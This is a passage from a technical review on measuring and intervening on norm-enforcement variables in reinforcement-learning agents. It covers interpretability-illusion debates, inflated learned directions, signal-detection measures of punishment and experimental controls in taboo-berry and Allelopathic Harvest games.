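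Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the variation in a network's activations will rarely be perpendicular to everything the next layer ignores, so the supposed symptom is ordinary in distributed representations. They showed that even the toy network's third unit, which really carries the signal, fails the first check. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this shortened vector has only 20% of the original effect.

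That figure depends on the vector's length. The formula for a swap requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the row-space part to that length restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the calculation shows the opposite. Even with rescaling, the check fails to distinguish the illusory direction from the third unit in this example. The toy network outputs a single number, so its row space is a single line, and both directions have the same rescaled row-space part and pass. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since rotating its hidden layer can make the illusory direction the faithful one.

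The reply is stronger on the language-model experiments. The suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing worth explaining. They add that a fall in preference can look large when little has changed. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one decision, so three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it.

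A further objection is that a direction trained on a single pair of facts, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments on factual recall, can simply learn to produce the desired answer. For an enforcer, the equivalent mistake would be to train and test a direction on the same encounter.

### How training inflates a learned direction

A learned direction can also have a larger effect than the entire state it belongs to. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, traced this to the way researchers train such directions. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let *u* now describe how sensitive the output is to each part of the state. To a first approximation, swapping the whole state changes the output by *u*·Δ, while swapping along one direction *d* changes it by

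(*u*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole swap, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the others together push the output the opposite way. For example, with Δ = (1, 0) and *u* = (1, 1), the whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and *u* has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. With *u* = (0, 1), the whole swap has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

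An objective that rewards ever larger effects will therefore favour a direction partway between what differs in the state and what moves the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models. At the last state before the output, swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction measurably could, and their effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the objective, training the directions to match the true effect, the median difference from it was 3%.

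In six smaller models, the cross-entropy directions had a larger effect on the output than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, they changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small. A simple difference between averages, which involves no training on the output, had an effect close to that of the whole-state swap on most tasks.

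Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. This would have flagged the suspect layer in GPT-2, where swapping along the learned direction had a far larger effect than swapping the whole state. It would also have flagged the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful, because swapping along that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. It would have missed the illusory direction in the toy network, which has the same effect as the whole state. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but does not show whether the network uses the learned direction.

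For the invented enforcer with three units, hiding the mark provides the missing evidence. The units are then (1, 0, 0) for a violator and (0, 0, 0) for an innocent player. Swapping the whole state leaves the firing score at 0, because A's memory of the act does not affect it, but swapping along the first two units still raises the score to 1. The two swaps looked equivalent in ordinary play because the memory and the mark always agreed.

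Tanyel and Ayvaz measured swaps in language models, so their figures do not carry over to steering or to recurrent agents, but the full swap is still a useful reference. Swapping A's entire memory between the twin episodes, where B eats different berries, gives the exact effect of A having seen the violation. If adding a direction makes A fire more often than the full swap does, the direction has some effect that the memory of a violation does not.

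### Overriding the classifier's prediction

All these methods would be easier to trust after a test on an agent whose violation variable is in a known place. The agent in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* would suit this test because its policy receives a one-bit prediction of whether the group would punish what it sees. An experimenter could take trained agents, stop all learning, and set this bit to 0 or 1 while leaving the image and memory unchanged. Vinitsky and colleagues varied whether the classifier stopped learning, whose sanctions it learned from, and how large the pseudorewards were, but they did not change the prediction that reaches a trained policy.

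The experiment needs four conditions, so that A faces both a free-rider and an agent that has done the accepted kind of work under each value of the bit. If the policy relies on the bit, A should zap the worker more often when the bit is 1 and spare the free-rider more often when it is 0. A should still zap sometimes in every condition, since agents in these games also zap to win food. The experimenter should hold the false value for several steps, because the LSTM retains information from earlier steps, when the value was true.

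The policy has a clear incentive to use the bit, because the pseudoreward for zapping depends on it. But the policy also observes the scene, and the classifier computes its prediction from a single image taken one step earlier. The policy could learn to make the same prediction from the image and ignore the bit. This becomes easier once the classifier stops learning, because the relation between image and bit is then fixed. Overriding the bit might therefore have a larger effect on agents saved before that point, when the scene predicted the classifier's output less reliably.

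If overriding the bit does change sanctions, the size of that change provides a benchmark for the other methods. The experimenter can train a probe to find the bit in the LSTM, steer or swap along the probe's direction, and compare the effect with that of the override. If the effect is only a third as large, the direction captures only part of the variable or the intervention comes too late. A larger effect means that the direction also affects something other than the variable.

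If sanctions do not depend on the bit, these agents cannot serve as a positive control for interventions, even if a probe decodes the bit perfectly. The experimenter would then need an agent that has no other source for the information. The taboo-berry control agent qualifies if it trains with the mark hidden and cannot see violations happen, because its extra input is then the only sign that the player in front of it has broken the rule.

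## Measuring whether enforcement changed

An agent might hit 90 marked players over a set of episodes, but only 18 after an experimenter deletes a violation variable from its hidden state. The agent may have stopped enforcing the rule, or it may have met fewer violators. The number of punishments equals the number of violations multiplied by the share of violations punished. With invented numbers, a population that commits 200 violations early in training and punishes 20% of them produces 40 punishments. Midway through training, 120 violations and a 75% share produce 90. Late in training, 20 violations and a 90% share produce 18, which is the lowest count even though the population punishes the largest share of violations.

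The populations that Köster and colleagues trained on the taboo-berry game followed a similar course. Agents first stopped hitting unmarked players. Hits on marked players then rose steeply, and fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries. Early in training, populations with two taboos punished more than those with one, but later they punished less, so comparing totals would lead to opposite conclusions at different times.

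The total number of zaps was just as uninformative in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Adding the Classifier Norm Model left the number about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and raised it in Clean Up, while the group's return improved in both games. Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that the agents must have changed how they used zapping, so they used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an agent of each colour was to be a target. As an invented example, suppose grey free-riders make up 5% of agents and receive 20% of zaps, while agents of the dominant colour make up 80% and receive 50%. A grey agent's risk of being zapped is then (0.20/0.05)/(0.50/0.80), or 6.4 times that of an agent of the dominant colour, even though 80% of zaps hit agents that aren't grey.

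*Altared Environments* separates zaps by target. Its sixteen agents play a version of Allelopathic Harvest in which zapping a red agent loses 10 points and zapping any other agent earns a net 10. In one condition, an "altar" in the middle of the map displays the approved colour. Correct zaps kept rising during training with the altar, whereas agents without it largely stopped zapping each other, even though several free-riders remained. Agents in both conditions also fired often at empty ground, which carried no penalty, so a raw count of shots would have hidden the difference. However, the count of correct zaps also depends on how many targets are available, and agents sometimes turn grey after eating, which creates new targets even when everyone plants the approved colour.

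### Strikes per opportunity

To measure enforcement, an experimenter needs to know how often A strikes a violator when it has the opportunity, and how often it strikes a non-violator when it has the opportunity.

The experimenter also has to decide how long one opportunity lasts. If A fires at a violator with a probability of 20% per step and at an innocent player with a probability of 1%, it will have fired within ten steps 89% of the time for the violator and 10% for the innocent player. Counting every step separately gives long encounters more weight. These mostly involve innocent players, because a hit removes a violator's mark and ends the encounter. Using the first ten steps that a player spends in range as one opportunity treats both groups alike.

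Strikes per opportunity may not reflect a change in pursuit. If A stops chasing violators but still fires at those who wander into range, the rate stays the same while most violators escape. The share of visible violators that A brings into range should therefore be reported with the two strike rates.

### Sensitivity and bias

A drop in strikes on violators can mean that A no longer distinguishes them from other players, or that it has become less willing to strike anyone. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains the basic model, in which each case produces an internal signal of varying strength and the decision-maker responds when the signal exceeds a cut-off. For an enforcer, the signals from innocent players form one bell curve and those from violators form another with a higher mean.

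Let *H* be the strike rate on violators and *F* the strike rate on others. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The sensitivity *d*′ is the distance between the two curves. The bias *c* is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them, and a positive value means the enforcer is reluctant to strike. The table applies the formulas to three invented cases. The first uses the strike rates from the earlier example, in which an enforcer hit 80 of 100 violators and 20 of 900 others.

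| Case | Strikes on violators | Strikes on others | Sensitivity | Bias | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited agent | 0.80 | 0.022 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 89% |
| Discrimination lost | 0.30 | 0.022 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Mostly reluctance | 0.30 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 65% |

The two edited agents differ in sensitivity but hardly in balanced accuracy. When discrimination is lost, A strikes innocent players as often as before but misses most violators. Its bias, *c*, also rises, because the violators' curve moves closer to the innocent players' curve and shifts the midpoint between them, while the cut-off stays in place relative to the innocent players. So a higher *c* alone is weak evidence of reluctance. The strike rate on innocent players is more informative, and in the last case it falls to a tenth of what it was.

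That case may involve no loss of discrimination at all. The taboo-berry agent turns a score for each action into a probability, so subtracting a constant from the firing score divides the odds of firing by the same factor for every target. Subtracting 2.3 would turn the unedited agent's rates into about 0.29 and 0.002, almost exactly those in the last row. Sensitivity would fall by about half a point only because the agent's choices do not follow the bell-curve model. A better measure for such an agent is the difference in log odds:

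ln[*H*/(1 − *H*)] − ln[*F*/(1 − *F*)]

A uniform change in the firing score does not affect this difference, provided that A was equally likely to strike every player within each group. The difference is 5.2 for the unedited agent, 2.9 when the agent loses discrimination, and 5.4 in the last case. Experimenters should report it alongside sensitivity.

All these measures depend heavily on a few mistakes. A rate of 0.002 over 900 opportunities is about two strikes, and if there are none, *z*(*F*) is infinite. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of trials. No strikes in 900 opportunities then counts as a rate of 0.0006, and none in 100 as 0.005. With a rate of 0.30 on violators, sensitivity is 2.7 in the larger sample and 2.1 in the smaller one, although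 A never hit an innocent player in either. The experimenter should therefore compare conditions with equal numbers of opportunities. In a simulation, the experimenter can also avoid relying on counts of rare events by reading the probability of firing directly from the policy at each opportunity and averaging it.

### What four hypotheses predict

A fall in sensitivity shows that the deleted variable helped A pick out violators, but that variable might represent the violation itself, the payoff A expects from a strike, the target's appearance, or A's own preparation to fire. The table gives the predictions for each possibility, assuming that the intervention works and that A has no second copy of the information.

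| What the variable represents | If the experimenter removes it | If the experimenter raises it for an innocent player | If the taboo moves to another berry and A can learn of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken rule | A stops singling out violators but still hunts other profitable targets | A pursues the player, then strikes | It rises for players who eat the newly forbidden berry, even without a mark |
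| Expected payoff | A stops singling out any profitable target | A pursues the player if the expected gain exceeds that from nearby berries | It follows the new rule only where punishing violators still pays |
| Appearance | A ignores the mark, even on a player who did nothing wrong | A treats the player as marked | It keeps responding to the mark, whichever berry causes it |
| A motor plan | A still approaches violators, but its firing no longer depends on the target | A fires, perhaps without turning towards the player | It changes only when A's own strikes change |

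In the ordinary taboo-berry game, removing any of these variables could reduce strikes on violators. To tell the variables apart, the experimenter needs the staged scenes, such as those with a bounty on an innocent player or a violator without a mark.

Timing can also help distinguish a variable for broken rules from a motor plan. After the taboo changes, the variable might respond to the new offenders before A starts punishing them, but a motor plan could not, because it exists only when A is about to act. The experimenter can check this in cases where A sees the newly forbidden act but cannot punish it because its beam is recovering or the offender is out of reach.

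### Changing the rule

The most direct test is to move the taboo from one berry to another and hide the mark, so that an agent that only detects the mark's colour cannot pass. If the mark stayed visible, agents would strike marked players almost as often as before, but compliance would collapse because they have learned to avoid the old berry and not the new one. Violations and punishments would both jump, even though no agent had changed how it enforces the rule.

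If the mark is hidden, A needs another way to learn the new taboo. Köster and colleagues' agents met the same taboos in every episode, so they did not need to store in memory which berry was currently forbidden. A fair test would use agents trained on taboos that change between episodes and given some evidence of the current one. The experimenter could instead let existing agents keep learning after the swap. Their weights would then change, so the experimenter should apply the old probe before fitting a new one. If only the new probe detects the new offenders, the agent may have learned a second variable for the new berry instead of updating a general one.

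Comparing the poisonous taboo with the harmless one tests whether the variable depends on harm. In populations with both taboos and hidden marks, the experimenter can fit the deletion on players who ate the poisonous berry and measure strikes on players who ate the harmless one. If strikes on both groups fall equally, the two taboos share a variable. That variable is unlikely to represent poison, since agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, and an enforcer loses nothing when someone else eats it. But the variable could represent expected payoff, because punishing either offence earns 15 points.

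The third approach places A in a group with a different rule. The altar in *Altared Environments* could be a convenient way to do this. When an agent steps on the altar, the game copies the displayed colour into a memory slot that forms part of the agent's observation. An experimenter could change the display, or overwrite the slot, and see whether the agent starts zapping those who plant the previously approved colour. However, the altar showed red throughout the reported experiments, so the agents could have learned to zap anyone who was not red without reading it. Their higher rewards therefore do not show that they used the altar as a source of rules. The test requires agents trained with different colours on the altar.

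*Normative Modules* (2024) studies a harder case, in which language-model agents face several possible sources of rules, called classification institutions, and must work out which one their group treats as authoritative. An institution successfully coordinates the group if no agent can gain by sanctioning according to a different classification while everyone else follows the institution's. An experimenter could place the same agent in one group that punishes according to a given institution and in another that ignores it. An agent that represents the group's rule should enforce the institution's verdicts only in the first group. If it enforces them in both, it may simply be obeying the institution.

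Classifier Norm Model agents with frozen classifiers should fail such a test, so they could serve as a negative control. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions, and they call an actor sensitive to sanctions if adding memories of an act being punished makes the actor less likely to perform it. If A can adapt, an experimenter could show it zero, one, two or four punishments of blue-eaters and measure both the decoded variable and A's strikes after each number.

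*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations can extract abstract rules of enforcement that apply to new ones. In an equivalent test, A would watch others punish one forbidden act and then face a different act forbidden by the same rule. If A failed, the result would need careful interpretation, since even the language models in NormGym learned little from sanctions on other agents.

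### Rule or expected payoff?

Even if an agent passes these tests, the variable that drives its punishment might contain nothing beyond predicted payoff, in which case calling it a rule variable would only rename that prediction. Köster and colleagues' agents punish only for reward, and an agent earns 15 points for hitting a violator.

Accounts that define norms by sanctioning offer a partial reply. Leibo and colleagues hold that a conventional pattern of sanctioning makes behaviour normative. If they are right, a variable that tracks what the group would punish already tracks the norm. An agent would have nothing further to represent about whether an act is forbidden, so it would be unreasonable to demand more of an artificial one.

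This reply applies to predicted sanctions but not to every predicted payoff. Leibo and colleagues contrast sanctions, whose meaning depends on convention, with the rewards of reinforcement learning, which are numbers set from outside. The 15 points in the taboo-berry game are such a reward. Agent A would earn them for hitting a marked player even if no other agent ever punished anyone, so a variable that tracks A's own gain need not represent the group's behaviour at all.

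Oldenburg and Tan distinguish the epistemic side of norm learning (what the rules are) from the motivational side (why agents follow them). A variable could represent the rule while a separate estimate of payoff determines whether A acts on it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring people's intrinsic motivation by how much their compliance depends on external reward. Varying the reward for punishing would similarly help separate the two sides in A.

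For example, the game could show a light that is on when hitting violators earns reward and off when it doesn't, and switch it several times per episode. The marks would be hidden, so A would benefit from remembering offenders while the light was off so that it could punish them later. After training, a variable for the current reward for hitting violators should fall whenever the light goes off, but a variable for an unpunished violation should stay high even as A hits violators less often. This second variable might still represent future reward, but it would do so by recording who had broken the rule, which is most of what the stronger claim requires.

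### Fixed scenes and live play

Changing one enforcer also changes what the other agents encounter. Suppose seven players are equally likely to hit B after it breaks the rule, and the experimenter stops one of them from punishing. If the other six each act independently at a constant rate, B stays marked about 17% longer on average, but somebody still punishes nearly every violation. The group's total number of punishments would barely change, even though one agent had stopped enforcing the rule. That agent might even get more opportunities to punish, because violators would stay marked for longer.

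Köster and colleagues describe actions in live play as "entangled and interdependent". Their tests in empty rooms avoid much of this problem. An experimenter can run many copies of the edited and unedited agents in the same scene, so any difference in behaviour must come from the edit or from chance. The experimenter should report the share of trials with a strike separately from the time to a strike, since the average time until A acts can rise if A becomes slower or more often does nothing.

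Isolation does not remove every confound. In live play, populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 across 15 populations with one taboo and −0.39 across 15 with two. In the empty rooms, the correlations were −0.86 and −0.46. Neither two-taboo correlation was statistically significant. The rooms controlled what the agents faced during the test, but not how they had trained. A population that learned everything faster could have punished more early and avoided poison later without one causing the other. Intervening on the same trained agent avoids this problem.

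A third method replays observations recorded during ordinary play through the edited agent and reads its firing probabilities without carrying out its actions. The edited and unedited agents therefore face the same opportunities. This method complements the staged scenes but cannot measure pursuit, because the recorded scene doesn't respond to the agent's movements.

Live play is still necessary to find out whether the variable affects the society. If the experimenter edits every enforcer and lets the population keep learning, violations may rise because breaking the rule has become safer. This would test how well the norm survives, and the result would depend on how the other agents learn as well as on the variable. The group's total reward is a poor substitute for this test because it depends on the number and accuracy of punishments as well as on foraging. Köster and colleagues calculate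 that a hit on a marked player lowers the group's total by 20 points and a hit on an unmarked player lowers it by 55.

### Compliance, and what counts as one observation

A's own compliance with the rule is a separate outcome. Oldenburg and Tan note that complying with norms is generally harder than recognising compliance. An agent might therefore identify violators well and still break the rule itself. It might also avoid forbidden berries without responding to others who eat them. The experimenter can measure compliance by comparing how often A eats a forbidden berry when it has the chance with how often it eats a permitted one. The comparison is necessary because an agent that stands still never breaks the taboo.

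If deleting the variable makes A punish less and also eat forbidden berries, A may use one representation for both its own acts and other players' acts. If only A's punishing changes, the variable is more likely specific to enforcement. Either result is consistent with the variable driving punishment, so a study should not treat unchanged compliance as a failure.

Like probe scores, each of these outcomes needs to be replicated across separately trained populations, because agents from the same population can have correlated results. If the correlation is 0.5, 12 agents from one population provide about as much information on the average effect as 1.8 independent agents (12/(1 + 11 × 0.5)).

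Populations can differ greatly, so an experimenter who studied only one could easily mistake its peculiarities for a general result. Köster and colleagues found that some populations with one taboo went back to frequently hitting unmarked players after they had learned to punish accurately, while populations with two taboos did not. Vinitsky and colleagues ran training 20 times in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 times in Clean Up, and final returns varied widely between runs of the same game.

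The result can also depend on when the agents are tested. Köster and colleagues compared the group returns of their one-taboo and two-taboo populations in ten periods of training and found a significant difference in three. Two of these remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons. Experimenters should fix the stage of training in advance, because if they chose saved agents after seeing the results, they could pick the most favourable period.

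For each population, a simple analysis takes the average drop in sensitivity after deleting the violation variable and subtracts the average drop after deleting a matched control direction. If there were no real difference between the two, deleting the violation variable would produce the larger drop in at least 12 of 15 populations only 1.8% of the time.
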